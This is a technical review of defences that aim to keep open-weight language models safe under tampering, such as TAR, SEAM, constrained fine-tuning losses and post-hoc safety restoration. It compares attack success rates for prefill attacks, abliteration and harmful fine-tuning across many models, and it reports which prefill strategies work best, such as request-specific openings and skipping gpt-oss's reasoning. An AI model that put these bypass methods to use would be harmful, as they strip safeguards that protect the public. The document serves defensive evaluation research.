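$$\min_\theta\;\; \cos(g_h, g_b) \;-\; \log L_h(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,L_r(\theta)$$

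The cosine is the self-destructive part. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_h$, and to a first approximation this changes the loss on ordinary tasks by

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\; g_h \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_h, g_b)$$

If the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary ability point the same way, training on harmful answers also improves ordinary ability. When the cosine similarity between them is near −1, each step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at ordinary tasks, and larger steps do more damage.

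The middle term pushes the model away from harmful answers. Its gradient is $-g_h/L_h$, so the push weakens as the loss grows. It is twice the size of the ordinary gradient at a loss of 0.5 and a seventh of the size at a loss of 7. This avoids the runaway losses that Tamirisa and colleagues warn of when a defence maximises cross-entropy directly. The refusal term keeps the model refusing and, according to Kuo and colleagues, also preserves its usefulness.

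The cosine constraint has two weaknesses. It covers only the ordinary data used in training (Alpaca, in SEAM's evaluation), and it describes the gradients only at the weights where training ended. *Self-Destructive Language Model* leaves for future research attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving general ability.

### Neither loss puts much pressure on the continuation

The two-parameter worked example gives a rough idea of what these objectives do to prefills. Here $a$ and $c$ are again the chances of a harmful opening and a harmful continuation, with log-odds $u$ and $v$. TAR's preference loss for refusals depends on how much more probable a refusal is than a complete harmful answer:

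$$\Delta = \log(1-a) - \log(a\,c), \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial u} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial v} = -(1-c)$$

After six steps of simulated attack on the shallow model, when $c$ is 96.1%, the signal on the continuation is 0.039, about 26 times weaker than the signal on the opening. For the shallow model at release, the middle term of SEAM's loss similarly pulls 20 times as strongly on the opening as on the continuation. A safety recovery example, by contrast, pulls on that model's continuation with a strength of 0.95.

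In both defences, the safety data contains harmful answers from their first word, so training acts mostly on the opening, as it does in ordinary safety training. TAR and SEAM should therefore leave $c$, and so the success of a prefill, roughly unchanged. This reasoning is incomplete, because a real harmful answer has hundreds of tokens after the opening, each of which adds a little to the training signal, and the network uses the same weights for all of them. SEAM's cosine term also acts on every weight, and the example can't predict how that affects the continuation.

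### How long the resistance lasts

Independent evidence that TAR resists fine-tuning, the attack it was built for, is much weaker than the original results. In a 2025 re-test summarised by Zloczower and colleagues, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations for harmful answers towards random noise. They found that changing the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers.

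Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 76.6% for the undefended model, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. TAR lowered the rate substantially, though half the requests still got a harmful answer, while SEAM barely lowered it. The attack success rate doesn't measure general ability, which SEAM is supposed to destroy, so the SEAM model could still be less useful to an attacker than the undefended one. The SEAM model can't have collapsed completely, however, because a judge would rarely mark gibberish as harmful.

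They trained their TAR model against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 steps for the original and found that longer simulations hold an attacker back for longer, so the 50.4% may understate what TAR could do with longer simulations.

Zloczower and colleagues give a general reason to expect such defences to fail under enough fine-tuning. The developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. The paper sorts the loss functions of fifteen defences into four templates, each of which protects the model only against a limited attacker.

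| Template | What the training protects | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour under small changes to activations or weights | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that carry little an attacker can use | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The outcome of a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | A link between learning harm and losing ability | SEAM, SDD |

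Nothing enforces these properties after release. SEAM's gradients are opposed at the released weights, but each step of fine-tuning moves the model away from those weights. TAR trains against attacks of 64 steps, so its resistance to longer attacks depends on generalisation.

They did not test TAR or SEAM, but the six defences they tested include methods related to both. Each attack used LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, with measurements at 21 checkpoints. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. At the highest learning rate, Vaccine on Llama-2-7B went from 0.013 to 0.393 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, while general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP, which is designed to make harmful training destroy the model, went from 0.028 to 0.521 on Zephyr-7B-β. Its general ability fell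 from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13%, which is too small to count as destroying the model.

VAA came closest to being an effective defence. On Qwen3-8B its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, but ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker got a much less capable model. VAA on Zephyr was the only defence that lasted, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, even before any attack, the defended model's ability score was 0.425, more than a third below the undefended model's 0.664.

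Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and one dataset, and a longer attack might have broken VAA as well. The evidence so far suggests that the defences delay attacks, and that the length of the delay depends on the model and the learning rate.

### A generic prefill against TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues observed that a pretrained model already contains much harmful knowledge, and that attackers mostly fine-tune it to remove the refusals that block access to that knowledge. If so, an attacker may be able to skip the fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and SEAM, then attacked the resulting models without any gradient steps. In the prefill attack, every answer began with the same generic, agreeable sentence. They also abliterated each model and tried the two attacks together. The table shows the attack success rates on three collections of harmful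 requests, with a 13-billion-parameter model judging each response yes or no.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
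| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The large failures all come from abliteration, and prefills did not break these defences on this model. The prefill never added more than nine points to the success rate, and on BeaverTails the defended models resisted it better than the undefended one did. The paper's abstract can suggest otherwise because it groups the two attacks together and gives a range of 16% to 96%.

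On the other two collections, the advantage over the undefended model mostly disappears. Under the prefill, SEAM gave harmful answers to 7% of requests on AdvBench and 10% on HarmBench, compared with 10% and 11% for the undefended model. TAR did worse than the undefended model on both. Its 27% rate on HarmBench has little to do with the prefill, since it gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests with no attack.

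A prefill sets $a$ to 1, so the prefill column estimates $c$ for this one opening. If TAR and SEAM did not change the continuation, as the two-parameter example suggests, all three models should score about the same. SEAM does score about the same as the undefended model on AdvBench and HarmBench. On BeaverTails, the defended models score less than half the undefended rate, so the training must have changed the continuation there to some extent.

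The prefill was weak, which limits what these small numbers can show. On the same model and the same AdvBench collection, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful answers to 47.4% of requests with a four-token opening, compared with 10% for the generic sentence. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the undefended model is clearly far from safe under prefills in general. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that optimised prefills could do better but did not try them. Their table doesn't show whether SEAM's 6% would become 10% or 60% against an attacker who writes a separate opening for each request.

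Under this prefill, TAR looks more robust than SEAM on the smaller models, although SEAM did better than TAR on all three collections with the eight-billion-parameter model. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the prefill raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails from 16% to 37% with no defence and from 3% to 20% with SEAM. SEAM still helped, but its rate rose nearly sevenfold. With TAR the rate fell from 6% to 3%. On Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the rates under the prefill were 20% with no defence, 16% with SEAM and 4% with TAR.

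### Why the abliteration figures need care

For abliteration, Kuo and colleagues tried all 32 layers of the model at three strengths and counted a request as broken if any of the 96 edited models answered it harmfully. They tried the prefill only once per request. Part of abliteration's measured success therefore comes from repeated attempts, so the gap between the columns overstates the difference between the attacks.

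They also report results with fewer tries, which allow a fairer comparison. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, one setting picked at random succeeded 4% of the time, less often than the prefill. The setting that had worked best on a separate set of requests succeeded 58% of the time, and ten settings picked this way reached 70%. An attacker who does a little preparation gets most of the effect from a single edited model, so SEAM is weak to abliteration even without many tries. Against TAR, one setting picked this way succeeded 6% of the time, slightly below the prefill's 9%, so TAR's 26% on that collection comes from the number of tries.

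The figures for TAR are also inconsistent. Another comparison in the same paper, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and BeaverTails, puts abliteration's success against TAR at 83%. For HarmBench, two tables that should both report the full search of 96 settings give 33% and 77%. TAR's resistance to abliteration may be strong or nearly absent, and the paper doesn't settle which. (Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning.)

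Some of TAR's apparent safety may come from lost ability, since a less capable model may write fewer answers that a judge would call harmful. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for the SEAM model. The TAR and SEAM models refused about 2.5% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them will remain vulnerable to simple attacks. TAR's results fit that view, since the version that restricts knowledge kept a fine-tuned model close to guessing, while the version that protects refusals barely slowed attackers. A prefill can only bring out what a model knows, so it would do little to a model that has truly lost the knowledge. However, Kuo and colleagues tested defences trained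 on dialogue data about refusals, not the version that restricts knowledge.

### Prefills combined with system prompts

The ICML 2026 workshop paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* extends the test to other kinds of safeguard. It covers three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into pretraining. Unlike SafeLM, TAR and SEAM start from a model that learned harmful material first and safety afterwards, which is the usual explanation for shallow alignment.

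One attack combined a prefill with a malicious system prompt, which is text that the model's operator places before the conversation. The other removed refusals from the model's internal representations. Harmful responses rose substantially, and the paper concludes that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning.

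This supports the general pattern but adds little about prefills. A system prompt can make both a harmful opening and a harmful continuation more likely without a prefill, so an attack that combines the two doesn't show how much each contributes. The paper recommends testing a model against changes to its prompts, representations and weights before release, and the disagreement among the results above is a good reason to do so.

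### Defences that the provider applies during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training run. The work that introduced safety recovery examples also proposed a constrained loss for this case:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, and a larger $\beta_t$ holds position $t$ closer to it. The constraint multiplies the ordinary gradient at each position by a weight that shrinks as training makes the customer's token more probable than it was in the original model. The tested settings were $\beta = 0.5$ for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as in the original model, the gradient is 48% of its ordinary size at the first token, 2% at the next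 four and 89% after that.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. Fine-tuning it to be absolutely obedient gave rates of 79.5% and 8.1%, respectively. With the constrained loss, the model still learned to summarise dialogues almost as well as with the ordinary loss, but its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

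These are much better fine-tuning results than TAR or SEAM has achieved for refusals, but a prefill bypasses the mechanism behind them. The constraint limits changes to the first five tokens and leaves the later ones nearly free, so training on harmful answers can still raise $c$. In the worked example, suppose the probability of a harmful opening stays at 1% while the deep model's continuation trains normally for six steps. Without a prefill, the model then gives harmful answers 0.7% of the time. With one, the rate is 73%, up from 5% before training. A provider that relies on this loss would have good reason to refuse prefilled requests to the fine-tuned model.

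A penalty on drift from the original model can also apply to the whole answer. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on harmless data, including one with a KL penalty, and tested the resulting models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt, none of them a prefill. Up to about 50,000 training tokens, the choice of objective hardly affected safety. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the ordinary loss made models more vulnerable than objectives with an added penalty or contrast. The KL penalty did not help consistently, though. Averaged over all training sizes on school mathematics, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with the ordinary loss.

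### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues repair the model after the customer's fine-tuning instead of changing the fine-tuning itself. (This paper is separate from the study of incomplete learning discussed earlier, which has the same first author.) They argue that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses the effects of safety training without erasing them. For six models, they compared the loss on each harmful example before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.995. The correlations were much lower, often near zero, on ordinary instructions and on the fine-tuning task.

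That evidence is suggestive at best, because a correlation shows only that the same harmful examples remain relatively easy or hard for the model, not that the model still refuses them. Fine-tuning did make these models much less safe.

The repair raises the loss on harmful text as far as possible while letting the loss on the customer's task grow by at most a small margin $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + \epsilon$$

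To find the direction in which to move, the method uses the curvature of the task loss, $H_{\text{retain}}$, which records how sharply that loss rises in each direction around the fine-tuned weights:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $H_{\text{retain}}$ favours directions along which the task loss is flat, so the model can become less likely to produce harmful text with little increase in task loss. Computing $H_{\text{retain}}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Bach and colleagues approximate it within the small LoRA matrices.

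They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and tested it on 382 AdvBench requests with and without a four-token prefill. The last column of the table is the rate without a prefill divided by the rate with one, which estimates how often each model starts its response harmfully on its own.

| Model | Harmful, no prefill | Harmful, with prefill | Implied harmful openings |
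| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.4% | 47.4% | 3.0% |
| After ordinary LoRA | 25.5% | 78.4% | 32.5% |
| After restoration | 3.0% | 63.0% | 4.8% |

(The estimate assumes that the supplied opening is about as compromising as one the model would write itself.)

The restored model inherits part of its weakness to prefills from the original model, which already failed on 47.4% of prefilled requests. Restoring the original behaviour exactly could not have improved on that rate. But the restored model is markedly worse than the original, because restoration removed 93% of the extra harm that fine-tuning had caused in ordinary use and only half of the extra harm under a prefill.

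The two columns suggest that benign fine-tuning raised the chance of a harmful opening about tenfold and also made the model more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had started. Restoration seems to have returned the chance of a harmful opening almost to its original level but repaired the continuation only halfway. The two-parameter example also predicts this, because raising the loss on whole harmful answers acts most strongly on their least probable part. For the LoRA-tuned model, it would act about three times as strongly on the opening as on the continuation.

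Two other methods for preserving safety through fine-tuning, SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, had similar results on this model. They cut harmful answers to plain requests from 25.5% to 8.1% and 11.0% respectively, but under the prefill both models gave harmful answers more than 63.0% of the time. A customer testing either model with plain requests would see most of the damage gone and would have no sign that prefills had become more effective than before the fine-tuning. Vaccine also exceeded 63.0% under the prefill, and it helped little even with plain requests, at 21.3%.

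Bach and colleagues also moved the weights of a restored Qwen-2.5-7B model in random directions and found that it stayed safe over a wider range than models repaired by other methods. This is a weaker test than a fine-tuning attack, because an attacker's gradient points in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. A model can stay safe under large random changes and still become unsafe after a small change in that direction.

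## What surveys of open-weight models show

The experiments described so far retrain one model and attack the result, while surveys attack many models as released. If a single property protected models against both prefills and fine-tuning, the models that resisted one attack best should also tend to resist the other best.

According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations. The only exception it names is gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

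### Fifty models under prefill attack

Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 50 models from six providers. They used 23 strategies for writing the opening of an answer, from plain agreement to invented citations, and prepared five versions of each for every request, for a total of 115 prefills per request.

They report two success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five versions of strategy $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ for the set of requests,

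$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_a S(r,a)$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is the success rate of an attacker who picks one strategy and uses it for every request, while $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is the success rate of an attacker who tries all 23 strategies on each request. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is therefore never lower than $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}$.

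For the baseline, they divided the answers from 115 tries without a prefill into 23 groups of five and applied the same two formulas. The baseline therefore also measures the effect of resampling. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is the attack success rate with 115 tries, and $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is the rate with five tries, slightly inflated because it uses the most successful group.

The table shows results for six large models on the 179 requests about mass-casualty weapons and similar harms. The gpt-oss figures are for attacks that skip the model's reasoning stage.

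| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best strategy, 5 prefills | All strategies, 115 prefills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
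| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

(The text of the study puts the best strategy against Qwen3-Next Instruct at over 90%, but its table gives 87.2%.)

A model's resistance to resampling is a poor guide to its resistance to prefills. With Kimi-K2-Thinking, 115 plain attempts succeeded on only two more of the 179 requests than five attempts did, but a single prefill strategy succeeded on 91.6% of the full set. We would expect this pattern from a model with a very small chance $a$ of opening harmfully and a large chance $c$ of continuing harmfully after such an opening. DeepSeek-R1 was far weaker than Kimi under plain resampling, but the two were practically the same under all the prefills.

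The 83.2% for DeepSeek-R1 counts harmful material in the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, even if a refusal follows. When Struppek and colleagues made the model skip the reasoning stage, 115 plain tries succeeded on only 14.0% of requests. On a broader set of 313 harmful requests, with reasoning, the figure was 21.7%. Counting the reasoning makes sense because an attacker with the weights can read it, but the 83.2% does not mean that the model's final answers were harmful 83% of the time.

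Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most robust model in the table, partly because of how the study combines its two judges. The model's $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ of 75.4% counts only answers that both judges scored as strongly harmful, and they often disagreed about which answers those were. Taken alone, one judge put the rate at 95.5% and the other at 100%. The attack could also have been stronger. A prefill that imitated the model's own reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and cutting the reasoning short after the prefill raised this to 83.8%.

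gpt-oss-120B shows how much depends on where the prefill goes. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of its reasoning, all 23 strategies together succeeded on only 25.1% of requests. When they skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, they succeeded on every request. Skipping the reasoning cost the model 10 to 54 percentage points on a mathematics test with almost every strategy, so the attacker got a less able model. A prefill written to match gpt-oss's usual safety reasoning avoided most of that cost. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

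Larger models were not generally safer under prefills. For the chat versions of Meta's Llama 3, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%, although plain resampling had a lower success rate on the largest model (67.0%) than on the smallest (88.8%). In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, prefills worked better as size increased, with success rates of 69.8% at 4 billion parameters and 84.4% at 235 billion.

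The choice of opening mattered more than the size of the model. Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic agreeable sentence succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an agreeable sentence that named the request on 47.1%, and the best strategy on 73.7%. Kuo and colleagues used a generic sentence to test TAR and SEAM, which is another reason to treat the low prefill figures from those tests as a lower bound.

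### Twenty-one models under tampering

Hossain and colleagues ran the corresponding survey for changes to the weights. Their 21 models have at most eight billion parameters each and include pretrained models, chat models and five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The nine attacks, none of which is a prefill, are two kinds of benign fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one that perturbs the model's internal representation of the input without changing the weights.

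Every model had at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping its general ability within the 10% limit. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful answers to requests that contain a jailbreak trick, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82 and harmful LoRA training 0.81, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

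Because the search covered 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, these figures are less likely to reflect a lucky choice of settings. The search also exposes weaknesses in defences that had only faced a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences with their published default settings to three models. Four of the defences left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended value on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to under 0.10, and the average harm score after an attack was still at least 0.70.

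They then searched for good settings for two of the defences, as they had for the attacks. They tuned each defence against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the data was harmful, and then searched again for attacks on the tuned model. Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster, a defence that simulates short attacks, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of either defence scored below 0.82. How well a defence appears to work on a given model can therefore depend heavily on how strong an attack the tester allows.

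Larger models were not more robust here either. In smaller tests with harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

### Measuring the whole training run

A test that looks only at the end of an attack gives the same result for a model that fails at step 50 and one that holds until step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on four kinds of biology data and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they multiplied safety, the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model got wrong, by capability, its average accuracy on three general tests. The **tamper resistance integral** is the area under that product over the run:

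$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published scores lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they appear to be averages over the run. Multiplying safety by capability at each moment prevents a model from scoring well by being safe early and capable late. The curves did not always fall steadily, and some models temporarily recovered during the attack.

The ranking is less informative than the method. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and the TAR version of Llama-3-8B came last with 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). The TAR model's safety score stayed high, but its average capability was only 0.144. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316, between the model with latent adversarial training (0.321) and the one with circuit breakers (0.297). Changing only the attacker's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than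 the gap between it and either of those two models.

The index also rewards models in which the attack has nothing to undo. A hypothetical model that gets 45% of the hazardous questions wrong and 70% of the general ones right, both before and throughout the attack, would score 0.315, higher than six of the 11 models in the study. TamperTest measures biology knowledge, not refusals, so a model that never learned the material counts as safe, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's synthetic training data may explain its first place.

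### The case for a shared weakness

The best evidence that models resistant to one kind of attack tend to resist others comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The study examined whether tampering with a model could predict how well it would resist prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One survey trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods of unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. It tested eight checkpoints from each method and one public TAR model, 65 models in total, against 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the input, for instance by searching automatically for text to add to the question. Of the other six, two perturbed the model's internal activations, one pruned its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology text,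 one with LoRA and one with all the weights. The survey measured how much accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose after each attack.

Three results support the idea that different attacks exploit a common weakness. Principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a table of results, found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across models and attacks. The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. This was still true for 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute contributed attacks that the researchers building the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning thus gave a conservative estimate of what an unseen input attack could achieve.

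Adding tampering results also improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four attacks as predictors. It did not improve predictions of the average input attack.

None of the 11 attacks is a prefill. Each input attack also had to work for any question with the same text, while the most effective prefills in the survey by Struppek and colleagues referred to the particular request. Answers to multiple-choice biology questions don't start with a refusal that a prefill could skip.

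Even for the attacks it covers, the study supports two separate goals about as well as one. Robustness that varies along three dimensions can include one for inputs and another for fine-tuning. In a hypothetical survey where resistance to prefills and resistance to fine-tuning were completely unrelated, two dimensions would explain all the variation. The strongest dimension that Che and colleagues found separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others. The input attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, while the tampering attacks correlated less with both the input attacks and each other.

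The success of benign fine-tuning, pruning and the two activation attacks tracked that of the input attacks, while fine-tuning on biology text was mostly more successful than the input attacks. Similarly, the recovery-trained model of Qi and colleagues held up much better against benign fine-tuning than against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

The table shows the most successful checkpoint for five of the eight methods. RMU steers the model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction, and ELM trains the model to write as someone ignorant of the subject would. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly.

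| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best input attack recovered one or two points from models trained with circuit breakers and RepNoise, while tampering recovered 36 to 40. For most methods, a single gradient step on non-hazardous biology text restored more than 25 points. A model's resistance to input attacks therefore predicted almost nothing about its resistance to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning results do give a "conservative estimate" of resistance to input attacks, but that estimate would be informative only if some useful model had resisted both. The only model that resisted fine-tuning was TAR, which scored 0.12 on a conversation test where the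 original model scored 0.78.

Part of the shared variation comes from the way the study measures success. Each entry in the table of results is the accuracy of model $i$ after attack $j$ minus its accuracy before any attack:

$$A_{ij} = W_{ij} - W_{i0}$$

The starting accuracy $W_{i0}$ is the same for all 11 attacks on a model. A checkpoint from early in training has forgotten little, so no attack can restore much, and this alone makes the attacks look related. Che and colleagues gave such checkpoints less weight, which reduces the effect. They also point out that their 65 models are not independent, because they include groups of eight checkpoints from the same training run.

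They repeated the analysis on refusals, which are closer to the question here, using nine released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but this is a weak result because nine models allow at most eight patterns. They found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, though tampering did correlate with Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a request over several messages. One of the nine models, DeRTa, had learned to refuse even after a harmful opening, much like a recovery-trained model, but fine-tuning still made it more harmful, as it did the others.

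### Models that appear in both surveys

Struppek et al. and Hossain et al. tested some of the same small models, so their results can be roughly compared. The table gives the success rate of the best prefill strategy on pretrained models and their chat versions, and shows how the chat version compared with the pretrained one after tampering.

| Model | Prefill, pretrained | Prefill, chat version | Chat version after tampering |
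| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 60.9% | 87.2% | more harmful |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 78.2% | 93.9% | slightly more harmful |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 86.6% | 92.7% | slightly more harmful |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 82.7% | 81.6% | less harmful |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 89.4% | 80.4% | less harmful |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 89.4% | 74.3% | less harmful |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.3% | 68.7% | less harmful |

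The two surveys agree on the direction for every model, even though they used different requests, judges and attacks. This agreement may not reflect a single underlying property, because the pretrained Llama models have had no safety training and their lower scores are unlikely to come from better refusals. Hossain and colleagues examined the components of the StrongREJECT score and the answers themselves. They found that after tampering, the Llama chat models refused about as often as the pretrained ones but scored as more harmful because they wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the chat models refused more and also wrote worse answers to harmful requests.

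Both attacks need the model to write a useful answer once it complies, so differences in ability can make two kinds of robustness look like one. Suppose the measured success of an attack on model $i$ is the quality $q_i$ of its answers times its willingness to comply, with willingness $w_i$ under a prefill and $v_i$ after fine-tuning. If $q$, $w$ and $v$ vary independently from model to model, the two measured success rates still go up and down together:

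$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log (q_i w_i),\, \log (q_i v_i)\big) = \mathrm{Var}(\log q_i)$$

Models also differ in pretraining data, in how their developers taught them to refuse, and in whether they reason before answering. A correlation across released models reflects these differences as well as robustness itself.

Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration, which removes a model's refusal direction. With five plain tries per request, abliterated copies of gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of requests. The original models rank in the same order by how often the best prefill strategy succeeds. But if the attacker prefills gpt-oss's reasoning instead of skipping it, the best strategy succeeds on only 17.3% of requests. gpt-oss is then the most robust of the three against prefills, though still the least robust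 against abliteration.

Robustness to prefills and robustness to fine-tuning also vary little across most of the surveyed models, so a correlation between them would be hard to detect. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters in the tampering survey all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks, and the full set of prefill strategies succeeded against nearly every model in the prefill survey. Defended models differ more. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training stopped almost all prefills on Llama-3-8B in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues tested released versions of both defences, and for each one at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while preserving the model's general ability.

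## Training objectives that aim at both threats

No defence described so far has proved robust to both prefills and fine-tuning. Researchers have tried several ways of training against both, and others have moved safety training into pretraining, but few have tested the same model against both threats.

### Recovery training followed by the constrained loss

Qi and colleagues tried the simplest combination, giving Llama-2-7B-Chat recovery training and then fine-tuning it with their constrained loss. This loss keeps the first five tokens of an answer close to what the model would have written before fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

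| Fine-tuning data | Recovery training only | Constrained loss only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, with the phrase | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Adding recovery training to the constrained loss made the result slightly worse on two datasets and better on the third. With 330 test requests, the gaps on the harmful examples and the backdoor are about two and six requests, which could easily be due to chance. The gap on identity shifting is about 17 requests, so it is more likely to be real.

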